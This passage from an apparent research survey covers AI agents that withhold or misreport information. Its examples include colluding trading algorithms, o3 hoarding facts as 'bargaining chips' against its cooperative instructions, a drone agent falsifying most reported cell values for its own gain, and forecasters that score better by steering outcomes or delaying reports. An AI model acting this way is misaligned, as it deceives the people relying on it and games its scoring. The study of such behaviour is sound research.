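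Other work suggests that conflicting interests do matter. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes robots that reduced their own chances of survival to help robots with which they shared information. *After 150 years of watching* discusses an earlier experiment in which Floreano and others varied several factors, including how closely related the robots were, and found that deceptive signalling could also emerge.

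The suppression was never complete. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so lighting up near the food did less harm and selection against it weakened. At the end, 11.2% of robots still emitted light more than half the time they were near food. A sample of only a few robots could easily have misrepresented the population.

How often robots signal can also be a poor measure of how much information they reveal. When Mitri and colleagues reduced the mutation rate, the robots emitted light near food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but the light remained just as informative because more robots were at the food.

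These robots learned to withhold information, but their reward was not a relative score. A robot earned points for its own time at the food. Selection compared 1,000 robots, only nine of which shared its arena, so helping those nine barely affected its rank. Sharing information harmed a robot because its neighbours took up space at the food, much as rival insiders use up a profit opportunity.

### Hiding by design

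Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, also produced agents that hide what they know, but by a different route. One agent knows which of several goals will pay off, and a second agent has to work it out by watching the first. The first agent trains alone, to maximize

expected reward + β × I,

where I is the mutual information between the goal and the agent's actions, or how much an observer could learn about the goal from each move. If β is positive, the agent earns extra for making its goal obvious. If β is negative, it pays a penalty for every clue.

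For example, a corridor might fork left and right at the far end, with the goal equally likely to be on either side. An agent that always walks along the wall nearer its goal reveals at the start which side the goal is on. With a negative β, the agent does better to walk down the middle and turn at the last moment. In two simple games, the observer earned less reward when agents were trained with a negative β.

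The designers made the agent hide by choosing the sign of β, and the agent learned only how to do it. No rival took part in the training. An experiment can show that an algorithm discovered withholding only if the reward has no term for secrecy and the algorithm learns to withhold because doing so raises the reward.

### Traders that learned to hold back

Trading profit is such a reward. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) use learning algorithms as the informed traders in a repeated version of Kyle's one-round market. Each period has a new asset with a new value. Two traders learn that value, submit orders and collect their profits.

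The traders used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how much each order x will earn in each situation s. After each period it updates one entry:

Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) Q(s, x) + α [profit + ρ × the best estimate for the next situation].

Here α sets the speed of learning and ρ is the discount factor, which was 0.95. The situation consisted of the current value and the previous period's value and price. The algorithms often chose orders at random at first, then did so less and less. On average, they chose each possible order at random about 1.3 million times, counting all asset values together.

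The algorithms learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders should, and earned more as a result. Dou and colleagues call this collusion, although it arose without agreement, communication or intent. Prices became less informative as the algorithms colluded more.

Two processes produced this restraint. One was punishment, which the algorithms learned when there was little noise trading and many investors ignored news about the asset's value. Both algorithms traded cautiously if the last price had moved only moderately with the value, but if it had moved a lot, they traded aggressively for a period or two, which reduced their profits. They earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from what the algorithms could observe, the extra profit disappeared.

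When there was a lot of noise, the algorithms held back because of a learning error. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so if noise traders bought at the same time as the algorithm, a large purchase lost a lot of money. The algorithm then lowered its estimate of that order's profit and stopped placing it, which left no new results to correct the estimate. After a lucky result, the algorithm placed the order again, and the new results soon corrected the overestimate. Bad luck therefore had a more lasting effect than good luck, and the algorithms abandoned large orders too early.

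To tell the two processes apart, Dou and colleagues forced one trader to place a larger order for a single period. With little noise, the other trader retaliated in the next period. With a lot of noise, the other trader didn't react, and the first earned more but then went back to its cautious orders. The caution in the noisy market looked like strategic withholding, but it went against each trader's own incentive, since trading aggressively would have earned more.

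### What a smaller order keeps out of the price

Tran and Yu studied a similar market with both Q-learners and language models. As described earlier, two traders would each order 0.71 times the asset's value if they competed and 0.53 times if they formed a cartel.

Suppose the two traders together order B times the value, and the value and the noise orders both have a standard deviation of 1. By the same calculation as for a lone insider, the order flow removes a fraction B²/(B² + 1) of the uncertainty about the value. This fraction is two-thirds for competitors but only 53% for the cartel, whose B is 1.06. The cartel's smaller orders are harder to distinguish from the noise, so more of the traders' information stays private.

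Tran and Yu first let Q-learners trade, and the learners' orders went 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. They then tested whether a threat of punishment kept the orders there. They copied the running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for a period, and compared the other trader's later orders in the two versions. Both versions used the same random draws, so any difference came from the forced move.

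The other trader never reacted, and the forced move raised the deviator's profit by 23% of what a competitor earns in a period. Myopic Q-learners, which can't take later punishment into account, held back even more. The cause was again that the algorithms abandoned large orders early. They stopped doing this when they also updated their estimates for orders they hadn't placed. Even with little noise, the response to the forced move was weak and the move was still profitable. This fits Dou and colleagues' finding that punishment was effective only when many investors ignored news about the value.

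The language models learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs a group of sessions, here eight, and makes the actions that did better than the group's average more likely. They trained in self-play, with each trader facing a copy of itself.

Some traders based on the model Qwen3-0.6B settled on an order size equal to the value shown in their prompt. In a market where noise orders had a standard deviation of 2, this earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would make. It also left half the uncertainty about the value unresolved, compared with a third under competition. Yet when one trader was forced to deviate, the other did not respond at all. The models also traded the same way when they were alone in the market, and when training credited them only with current profit.

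Copying a number from the prompt thus looked like collusion because of the amount of noise in the market. By the formula above, if the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the same orders would resolve 80% of the uncertainty, more than competing traders would. Traders based on the larger Qwen3-1.7B ended up close to the competitive level.

The audit did detect punishment by models that were instructed to punish and could see each other's orders. When a model with similar instructions saw only the total order flow, noise rather than cheating triggered most of its punishments.

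### Learning to respond to a rival

Tran and Yu also trained language models in a game where two firms repeatedly set prices. The firms have no secrets, but the experiments test each of the training conditions directly.

Against a rival that copied their last price, models whose training counted later profits kept their prices at the level a monopolist would choose, while models whose training counted only the current period's profit undercut the rival until prices were competitive.

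What the models learned also depended on their training partner. In self-play, they learned a fixed markup over cost and ignored the other firm's price. The copy they played against never cheated in any regular way, so they had nothing to learn from its behaviour. Models trained against a rival that often undercut them learned to match price cuts.

The model explored too little to learn how to stop that rival from cheating. A costly price war would have stopped it and earned more than matching its cuts, but in each of nine training runs, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities and never learned to wage one. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's responses with a price war and trained on the result, the model learned it in all four runs, though mostly for situations like those in which they had forced it. Q-learners, which try every price,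 discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience as the language models. With the same amount of experience, they discovered it in only one of 50 runs.

Silence should be easier to discover than a price war, because a model tries it whenever it leaves something out. Delay is harder, since the model must stay silent and then give the right report at the right time. Bluffing requires a misleading report and a later correction, and a model that rarely makes misleading reports will rarely be rewarded for one. These are inferences from the pricing game, where the language models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters. Larger models may explore differently.

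### One secret over many rounds

In the trading markets of Dou and colleagues and Tran and Yu, the asset's value changes every period, and the old value becomes public before the next trade. A trader who places a small order can't use the rest of the information later, because by then everyone has it. The algorithms in these experiments reveal less than competitors would, but the experiments can't show delay, which requires private information that stays useful for at least two rounds.

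*ABIDES-MARL* (2025) comes closer. It simulates a multi-period Kyle market in which both the informed trader and the market makers learn. Prices moved gradually towards the asset's true value, and the gap between them had a finite half-life. *ABIDES-MARL* treats this as the hallmark of Kyle's multi-period equilibrium.

Gradual prices alone don't show that the trader learned to delay, because even a myopic insider needs several rounds to move the price. In Kyle's market with equal noise in every round, a myopic insider closes half the remaining gap each round on average, for a half-life of one round. A forward-looking insider who can trade continuously closes the gap at a steady speed, so half of it remains at midday and a tenth remains when a tenth of the day is left. The shape of the price path is therefore more informative than the existence of a half-life. An even clearer test would be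 to train a second trader with credit only for current profits and see whether prices adjust faster.

### How noise hides the lesson

Kyle's insider needs noise to conceal its trades, but noise also makes it harder to learn that waiting is more profitable. In the two-round market described earlier, if the market maker sets prices for a forward-looking insider, that insider earns 0.88 on average, while one who ignores the second round when trading in the first earns 0.82. Profit in a single game has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a learner would have to play each strategy about 4,000 times before the difference in average profit reached twice its standard error. The Q-learners above had far more experience. Tran and Yu's language models had about 100,000 periods of play, which would be enough to compare these two strategies but could be too few to search through many.

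Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested how noise affects a related behaviour. Their agent had no private information, so it could neither withhold nor bluff. It traded 21 times and had to finish with no shares. In this market, many small purchases raise the price more than one large sale of the same total lowers it, so a trader can profit by buying in small steps and then selling everything at once.

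After 500 practice runs, the agent bought for 20 steps and sold at the last one. The result depended on how much the price fluctuated by itself:

| Standard deviation of random price moves | Learning agent's average profit | Statistically distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | No |

At the highest noise level, even strategies calculated with full knowledge of the market made no detectable profit in 1,000 test runs, so the agent may have learned something that the test was too noisy to detect.

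Tsaknaki and colleagues also tried a conventional method, which estimates how trades move the price and then calculates the best strategy. With 500 sample orders, it lost money at every noise level. With 5,000, it made almost nothing at the middle level but earned 0.0013 at the lowest, more than twice as much as the learning agent. Learning by trial and error therefore had its advantage at intermediate noise, where the agent could detect the better strategy but the effect of trades on the price was still hard to estimate.

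The study is weaker evidence that agents learn to manipulate for a later payoff. The reward at each step was the price times the number of shares bought, minus a trading cost, so buying increased the immediate reward. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the price-times-shares term, the agent sold first instead. The agent may simply have followed the immediate reward for 20 steps, until the rules forced it to close its position.

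### Training forecasters to beat a market

A developer could also train a language model on its score minus the market's score. If the training uses past questions, this can't teach the model to withhold, because recorded prices don't react to anything it does. Under GRPO, it is even the same as training on the absolute score. Suppose the algorithm samples eight forecasts for one question at one date. The market's score is identical for all eight, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average:

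[S(forecast) − S(market)] − [average S(forecast) − S(market)] = S(forecast) − average S(forecast).

Trading profit is a different reward because it depends on which bets the model makes, but past prices don't respond to bets either. A model can learn withholding from a market-relative reward only if it can choose what to disclose and the market reacts to that choice.

In the earlier example of two forecasters, A has evidence for a probability of 0.9, and B believes 0.6. Under the relative Brier score, A expects to lead B by 0.09 if it shares nothing and by 0 if it shares everything. Suppose A is a language model in training, and four of its eight sampled attempts share the evidence while four withhold it. On average, the attempts that withhold it score 0.045 above the group's mean and the others score 0.045 below, so training makes withholding more likely. Under an absolute score, all eight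 attempts would earn the same, and training would favour neither behaviour.

The training signal would still be noisy. In the one case in ten where the event doesn't happen, A's confident forecast does worse than B's, and the silent attempts score below the ones that shared. The model would also have to stay silent sometimes for training to reinforce silence. If each attempt had a 1% chance of silence, only about 8% of groups would include a silent attempt, and the other groups would provide no signal about silence. A false message that moved B to 0.3 would give A an expected lead of 0.36, so if the model ever sent one, training would reinforce it more strongly than silence.

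## Do language-model agents keep back what they know?

A language model can trade in a prediction market without being trained on trading profits, because a prompt can explain the rules and how traders are paid. If those rules reward waiting, an agent that withholds information has either worked out the strategy from the prompt or learned the habit in earlier training. An agent may also appear to withhold information because it doesn't understand what that information implies.

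Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 to test how well language models pool private information by trading. In each market, three traders bet on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in country A would exceed 1 million, each independently true with probability 0.5. The markets used the logarithmic market scoring rule, and the traders took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, so each traded once, twice or three times.

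The prompt contained the agent's private information, the past prices, the number of rounds, and a list of how far orders of various sizes would move the price. At every turn, the agent chose a trade and wrote a note that only it could read later. In half of the market designs, it also wrote a public comment. Galanis formed twelve teams from eight models, ranging from Gemini 3 Flash to small open-weight models. In eight teams, all three traders used the same model.

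There were four versions of the puzzle:

| Version | What each trader knows | The event happens if | What was actually true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two facts are true | All three facts |
| Medium | One fact | All three facts are true | All but trader 3's fact |
| Hard | One fact | All three facts are true | All three facts |
| Very Hard | Two of the three facts | Exactly two facts are true | All three facts |

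In the first three versions, the facts are complements. The method used earlier for two bits gives the value of each further fact, in bits:

| The event happens if | First fact | Second fact | Third fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two facts are true | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| All three facts are true | 0.138 | 0.156 | 0.250 |

The agent whose fact reaches the market last earns the most, so an agent with several turns has a reason to hold its fact back until the others have revealed theirs. In a three-round market, each agent trades only once and gains nothing by holding back. (Some markets opened at a price other than the prior, but a trader can correct such a price without revealing its own fact.) Secrecy that protects later profits should therefore be more common in the longer markets.

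### Wrong prices

All four versions use separable securities, so the price should in theory end up at the right answer. The median market gave the right answer a probability of 0.91, but the results depended heavily on the version. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with three frontier models of the time, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns give the share of markets whose final price was within 0.1 of the truth:

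| Version | Median probability of the right answer, January | Close to the truth, January | Close to the truth, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Almost 1 | 68.5% | 80.6% |
| Medium | Almost 1 | 69.3% | 100% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 44.0% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | 0.50 | 18.7% | 16.7% |

The Very Hard version is difficult because a trader has to learn something from a price that doesn't move. Trader 1 sees that facts B and C are true. The event then happens only if A is false, so trader 1 should set the price at 0.5. From this, the others can infer that B and C are not both false. Trader 2 sees that A and C are true and should leave the price at 0.5. If C had been false, trader 2 would have known that B was true and would have moved the price to 1. Trader 3 sees that A and B are true and can infer from the unchanged price that C is too. Since all three are true, the answer is no.

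The frontier models rarely managed this, but fewer of their Very Hard markets ended confidently wrong (10.4%, compared with 30.3% for the January models), and more ended within 0.1 of 0.5 (66.0%, compared with 37.6%). Galanis compares the models' limit with experiments in which people rarely get beyond two steps of reasoning about what others know.

The agents more likely failed to work out the answer than kept quiet about it, although either would leave the price stuck at 0.5. The frontier teams did no better in three-round markets, where agents could gain nothing by keeping quiet. In the Very Hard version, their mean squared error was 0.36 with three rounds and 0.26 with nine, while a price of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25.

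### Telling silence from error

The private notes help to separate the two. In one that Galanis prints, the agent knows its fact is true and correctly puts the probability of the event at 0.75 when the price is 0.5. It then decides to buy about 534 shares, calculating that this will raise the price to 0.995, which it describes as "still below my true belief". By the agent's own probability, the purchase had an expected loss of about £65, whereas moving the price to 0.75 would have had an expected gain of £13.

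This agent tried to use its information but made a mistake with the numbers. Another agent might write down the wrong probability because it misunderstood its information. Withholding is the likely explanation when an agent states the right probability, knows which trade would match it, and chooses a smaller trade or none. A written plan to trade later would strengthen the case. Notes are imperfect evidence, though, because a model may write a justification that had little to do with its choice.

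Profits can mislead in the same way. The average trader in the January markets lost £46, so an agent that never traded would have done better than average. If a developer trained such agents on their profits, they might learn not to trade just because their trades lost money. Their information would then stay private because they traded badly, rather than because it was worth more kept secret.

### Long notes and short comments

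Galanis reports that agents hoarded information in 99% of markets. This figure is the share of markets allowing comments in which private notes contained more words on average than public comments. The notes averaged 83.5 words and the comments 40.

The difference in length between private notes and public comments is weak evidence of withholding. An agent uses its note to work out a probability and compare possible orders, and the other traders don't need to see that arithmetic. A comment as short as "Fact A is true" can reveal everything the agent was told, while a long one about market conditions may reveal nothing. More capable models had a larger gap between notes and comments, by about 0.8 words for each point on an index of model capability, but they were no more likely to hide their facts. The gap probably partly reflects how much reasoning a model writes down.

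A second measure looks at what the comments contain. Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the trading models, sorted each comment by whether it revealed the agent's fact, avoided it or stated the opposite. Galanis then estimated how various conditions changed the odds of a more secretive comment, counting a lie as more secretive than an omission. The two measures often disagree:

| Condition | Change in word gap | Odds of a more secretive comment |
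|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of Easy | −1.2 words | 3.3 times as high |
| Hard instead of Easy | +2.4 words | 2.5 times as high |
| Very Hard instead of Easy | +5.7 words | 3.9 times as high |
| Agents knew the results of earlier markets | +14.9 words | 2.4 times as high |

The last row comes from a second wave of 1,728 markets, in which the prompt summarized the first wave's results. It listed every trader's score on the capability index and included the findings that individual traders made lower profits in smarter groups and that comments had no effect on accuracy. Any of this information could have made the agents more guarded. Galanis did not assign markets to the two waves at random, but used the same model versions in both.

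The comments are more informative than the word counts, but they still don't show that the agents were protecting later profits. Half of the prompts told agents to maximize their payoff in the current round and ignore the future. The other half told them to maximize their payoff over all rounds and to consider how a trade would affect other traders' beliefs. Agents given the second kind of prompt were no more secretive in their comments than agents given the first.

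The length of the market made no difference either. Compared with the same round of a three-round market, the odds of a more secretive comment were about 4% lower in six-round markets and 2% lower in nine-round markets. The estimates rule out a change much larger than 20% in either direction. The agents did leave facts out of their comments, but just as often when they had no later trades to protect.

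A trader who keeps a fact out of a comment may still reveal it by trading. In the Easy version, for example, an honest first trader moves the price to 0.75 if its fact is true and to 0.25 if it's false. The more capable January teams followed the honest prices closely in the Easy and Medium versions. Their rivals could therefore learn from the price what the comments left out, which may be one reason allowing comments didn't make the markets more accurate.

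### Why rounds 3, 6 and 9?

One pattern in the comments did look like planning. Agents were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the final rounds of the three market lengths. An agent that understood the game would hide its fact while it still had trades to make, and could reveal it at its last turn without losing anything.

The nine-round markets count against this explanation, because the agents also opened up in rounds 3 and 6, when everyone still had trades to come. Galanis points out that each trader also has its own last turn, which is round 7 for trader 1, round 8 for trader 2 and round 9 for trader 3. The next table gives the odds of a more secretive comment in nine-round markets, relative to trader 1's first turn:

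| | First turn | Second turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Trader 2 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Trader 3 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Only trader 1's odds fall in the last column, and by too little to distinguish from chance. If agents were timing their disclosures, the odds would fall sharply there. Trader 3 is the most open at every turn, including the two when it should hide its fact.

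The three-round markets had nearly the same pattern, even though each agent traded only once. Trader 2's odds were 0.65 and trader 3's were 0.53. In round 3, trader 3 was therefore about as open when it would never trade again as when it had two more turns.

Galanis suggests that the agents treated multiples of three as possible endings, but acknowledges that the cause could be trader 3's position, since trader 3 always trades in those rounds. Trader 3 has seen two other trades before its first comment, and may tend to explain how its own fact fits with them. In the four mixed teams, the same model was also always trader 3. None of these explanations involves an agent planning around its own last trade.

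These measures cover only the January models. The April models traded better in three of the four versions, and they or later models may also plan better.

### Withholding without a reward

Agents may also withhold information when they aren't rewarded for accuracy. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an environment in which agents lose nothing by sharing information and have a common goal. Ten copies of a model work at an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each starts with ten of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. The agent that submits a task earns $10,000. A public directory lists who has each piece, and agents can send as many messages as they like.

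Each agent has instructions to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue. A sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends, and answering a request doesn't change its own revenue. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits tasks immediately completed 204 tasks on average, while the model o3 completed 34.

A low total could mean that agents refused to share, or that they failed to ask for the right pieces or submit finished tasks. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one test, the system requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf, so they only had to answer requests and submit tasks. In the other, the system answered all requests truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives the number of completed tasks as a percentage of the simple program's total:

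| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly when nothing was automated, but for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well once the system made the requests, so it shared information when asked but was bad at requesting it. o3 could clearly request information and complete tasks, but it did well only when the system did the sharing.

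Withholding explains only part of o3's shortfall. With requests automated, o3 submitted only 42.6% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces. If it had submitted the rest, it would have reached about 36% of the simple program's total, and perhaps more, since each finished task brings a new one. It also answered 62% of requests, but even that rate can delay tasks that need several pieces. If each request has an independent 62% chance of an answer, an agent that needs four pieces has only about a one-in-seven chance of getting them all the first time it asks.

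The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that fail to cooperate, yet it answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated. When the system sent the requests automatically, the model's output fell by two-thirds. Automatic requests should have made the work easier, so they must have disrupted the agents, perhaps by flooding them with messages. The test therefore measures more than willingness to share.

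### Bargaining chips

The agents also had to write down private thoughts each round, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1% of o3-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one thought, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A phrase search can misread individual thoughts, but such errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference between models.

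Yadav and colleagues conclude that the withholding was deliberate, but some of o3's withholding and bargaining may have come from a mistaken belief that it would lose information by sending it. Another of o3's thoughts was "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." In fact, agents keep whatever they send. The instructions that Yadav and colleagues print tell agents to "transfer" information and don't mention that the sender keeps a copy, although an agent could notice this from its own list.

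Withholding information didn't directly raise an agent's own revenue, and it went against the goal in the prompt. It also failed as a bargaining strategy, since the ten o3 agents completed only about a sixth as many tasks as they could have. The setup had no accuracy score, and it didn't reward agents for beating a consensus or finishing ahead of the others.

The experiment therefore provides a baseline but doesn't test the effect of accuracy rewards. If o3 agents kept back 40% of what they knew in a forecasting contest, that would be little evidence that the scoring rule caused it, because they ignore about 40% of requests even when nobody scores them. Only an increase over the baseline would count as a response to the score. The baseline also has to come from the same model, because models differ so much.

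### A bonus for sharing

Yadav and colleagues tried three ways to improve cooperation. The first was a bonus of $1,000, or 10% of the value of a task, for each piece shared, so the senders could earn up to $4,000 between them for the pieces that one task requires. The second was to state the best policy in the prompt, which was to request everything needed, answer requests and submit finished tasks at once. The third was to hide the other agents' revenue.

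o3 responded to them as follows:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 34 | 60% | 45% |
| Bonus for sharing | 100 | 69% | 77% |
| Best policy spelled out | 63 | 57% | 73% |
| Rivals' revenue hidden | 42 | 51% | 53% |

The small bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output. It raised GPT-5-mini's by 75% and DeepSeek-R1's by 47%, but barely changed that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already shared freely. Greater willingness to share may not fully explain o3's gain, because the proportion of requests it answered rose only from 60% to 69%. The proportion of ready tasks it submitted rose much more, although the bonus paid nothing for submitting. Quicker answers could have increased output without changing the proportion of requests answered, but they wouldn't explain why o3 had previously left so many ready tasks unsubmitted.

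Hiding revenue is more relevant to relative pay, because agents who can see everyone's earnings may start to compete even if nobody rewards them for earning the most. With revenue hidden, output rose by 49% for GPT-5-mini, 29% for o3-mini and 22% for o3, but o3's increase could have been due to chance, and it answered fewer requests than before. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, which could also have been due to chance. This condition also removed the agents' memory of their own private thoughts and the public system messages, so any of the three changes could have caused the effects.

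### A relay that changed the numbers

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a reason to mislead another. Two simulated drones, Agent 1 and Agent 2, explore a grid whose cells are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator sends a list of target cells to Agent 1, which knows the true values. Agent 1 passes the list to Agent 2, which has no other source of information. Agent 2 picks a cell first, and Agent 1 then picks from the rest. Both are supposed to maximize the team's score first and their own score second.

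Huang and colleagues ran the game eight times, with four rounds in each run. Agent 1 reported 128 values, of which 72 (56%) were false. The share of false values ranged from 37.5% to 75% across runs. The most common changes were from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 2.

The first round of one run shows how an agent gained by lying. The four targets were worth −1, 0, 1 and 2. Agent 1 reported the 2 as a 0 and the 1 as a 2. Agent 2 picked the cell it believed was worth 2, which was actually worth 1, and Agent 1 took the real 2. The team scored 3 points, the same as if Agent 1 had been honest and Agent 2 had picked the best cell. But Agent 1 earned two of those points instead of one, so lying was its best move under the goals in its instructions.

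Each such swap makes two of the four reported values false, so a swap in every round would make half of all reported values false, which is close to the observed rate. Random copying errors would not favour swaps between 1 and 2, so incompetence probably does not explain most of the false values. But some false values served no obvious purpose. In the last round of the same run, Agent 1 also reported a −1 as a 1, which could have lost the team points if Agent 2 had picked that cell.

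Huang and colleagues call this risk "strategic information withholding or misreporting", but they count only false values, not how often an agent stays silent or delays. The reward also differs from an accuracy score, because Agent 1 gains by getting a better cell, not by knowing more than Agent 2.

The experiment had only one condition, so it can't show how much of the lying came from Agent 1's interest in its own score. Another version could reward Agent 1 only for the team's score, or let it pick its cell before Agent 2, so that it had nothing to gain from a swap. If the false reports largely disappeared, the incentive would be the likely cause. If they continued, Agent 1 would be misreporting without a reward, much as o3 withheld information without one.

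## What if the forecast changes the outcome?

Some forecasts affect whether the predicted event happens. If a newspaper predicts a bank run, for example, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. In the cases discussed so far, a forecaster who withheld or distorted information could change what other people believed, but not the outcome.

A performative prediction is one whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, according to Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to probability forecasts. Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the event's probability f(p). The forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people react to it. Oesterheld and colleagues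 treat self-consistency as the standard of honesty because it lets readers rely on the published number.

Suppose publishing p makes the probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, but it does badly under the Brier score:

| Published forecast | Probability after publication | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.2000 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
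| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.2000 |

The expected loss is 0.25 − 0.2(p − 0.5)², so every other forecast scores better than the honest one of 0.5. This happens because the forecast affects both parts of the expected loss, q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the true probability. A forecast of 1 adds 0.04 to the loss because it is inaccurate, but it lowers the first part from 0.25 to 0.16 by making the event more predictable. An accuracy reward therefore gives the forecaster an incentive to influence the outcome.

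### Waiting until it is too late to act

A forecaster can also influence the outcome by choosing when to report. Suppose an outbreak will happen with probability 0.95 unless officials intervene. They will intervene if they see a forecast of at least 0.5 in time, which will cut the probability to 0.5. The early forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss is 0.5, and that loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead waits until it is too late to intervene and then reports 0.95, the expected loss falls to 0.0475.

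The forecaster has this incentive to delay even without rivals, later trades or a relative score, because staying silent keeps the outbreak predictable. Rewarding accuracy can also favour publishing early. In the earlier example, if the event would have had a 50% chance without any forecast, waiting would give an expected loss of 0.25, while an early forecast of 0 or 1 would give 0.20.

Forecasting late can also be innocent, so a late forecast doesn't show that the forecaster was trying to protect a score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, mention a Covid-19 project that made only short-term forecasts, because new public health measures would have little effect on the outcome in so short a time. The short horizon makes the forecasts easier to evaluate but less useful for deciding on those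 measures.

### How far from honest?

The opening example is unusual because its honest forecast is exactly 50%. In most cases, even a weak influence on the outcome makes a dishonest forecast optimal. Suppose publishing a forecast p makes the event's probability 0.15 + 0.25p. The honest forecast is 0.2, since publishing it makes the probability 0.2, and its expected loss is 0.16. The best-scoring forecast is 0.05, which makes the probability 0.1625 and has an expected loss of 0.149.

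The penalty for a small misreport is very small because it depends on the square of the error. The benefit of making the event more predictable is proportional to the misreport, so it exceeds the penalty when the misreport is small enough. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects all strictly proper scoring rules. For any such rule, some influence function has only one self-consistent forecast, and another forecast scores better. If the function is smooth and drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

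Their bank-run example has three self-consistent forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. By their formula, a forecast of 100% would make the probability of a run 94.6%. The expected Brier loss of that forecast is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%. So the newspaper would get the best score by announcing that a run is certain, even though the honest 10% forecast would have left the bank fairly safe.

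Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper limit on how dishonest the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the forecast differs from the true probability by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example with an influence of 0.25, the limit is 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125, which equals the gap between the forecast of 0.05 and the true probability of 0.1625.

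For yes-or-no events, other scoring rules can make this gap as small as one likes, provided the designer knows a limit on the influence. But the stakes then have to vary enormously. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. Boeken and colleagues therefore change what the forecaster is scored on. They subtract an estimate of the event's own uncertainty, q(1 − q), and leave only the forecast error, (p − q)². The designer doesn't need to know q, but does need at least two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast. With two outcomes, their estimate is equal to

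(p − Y₁)(p − Y₂),

whose average is exactly (p − q)². In the opening example, this measure gives the honest forecast of 0.5 an average loss of zero and a forecast of 1 an average loss of 0.04. It also removes the reason to wait in the outbreak example, since 0.5 published early and 0.95 published late both have zero error. The difficulty is that an outbreak happens or doesn't happen only once, so there may be no second outcome to use.

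### Would a trained forecaster learn to steer?

These results show what a score rewards, assuming the forecaster knows how people will respond. They don't show that a trained model would steer outcomes. Training on past questions rewards neither steering nor withholding.

The same can be true when a developer repeatedly trains a model on the outcomes that follow its forecasts. Suppose the model in the opening example first publishes 0.9 and the event then happens 74% of the time. Retraining on those outcomes moves the forecast to 0.74, then to 0.644 and 0.586, and eventually to the honest 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. They find a similar result for prediction markets in which each trader has little influence on the price.

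Hudson describes other ways steering could arise. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Developers might keep the models with the best records, which steering might partly explain. A model trained on historical data might also start to steer once it learns that its forecasts affect events. Each of these could also favour silence or delay if the model can choose when to publish.

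### Forecasts that choose the action

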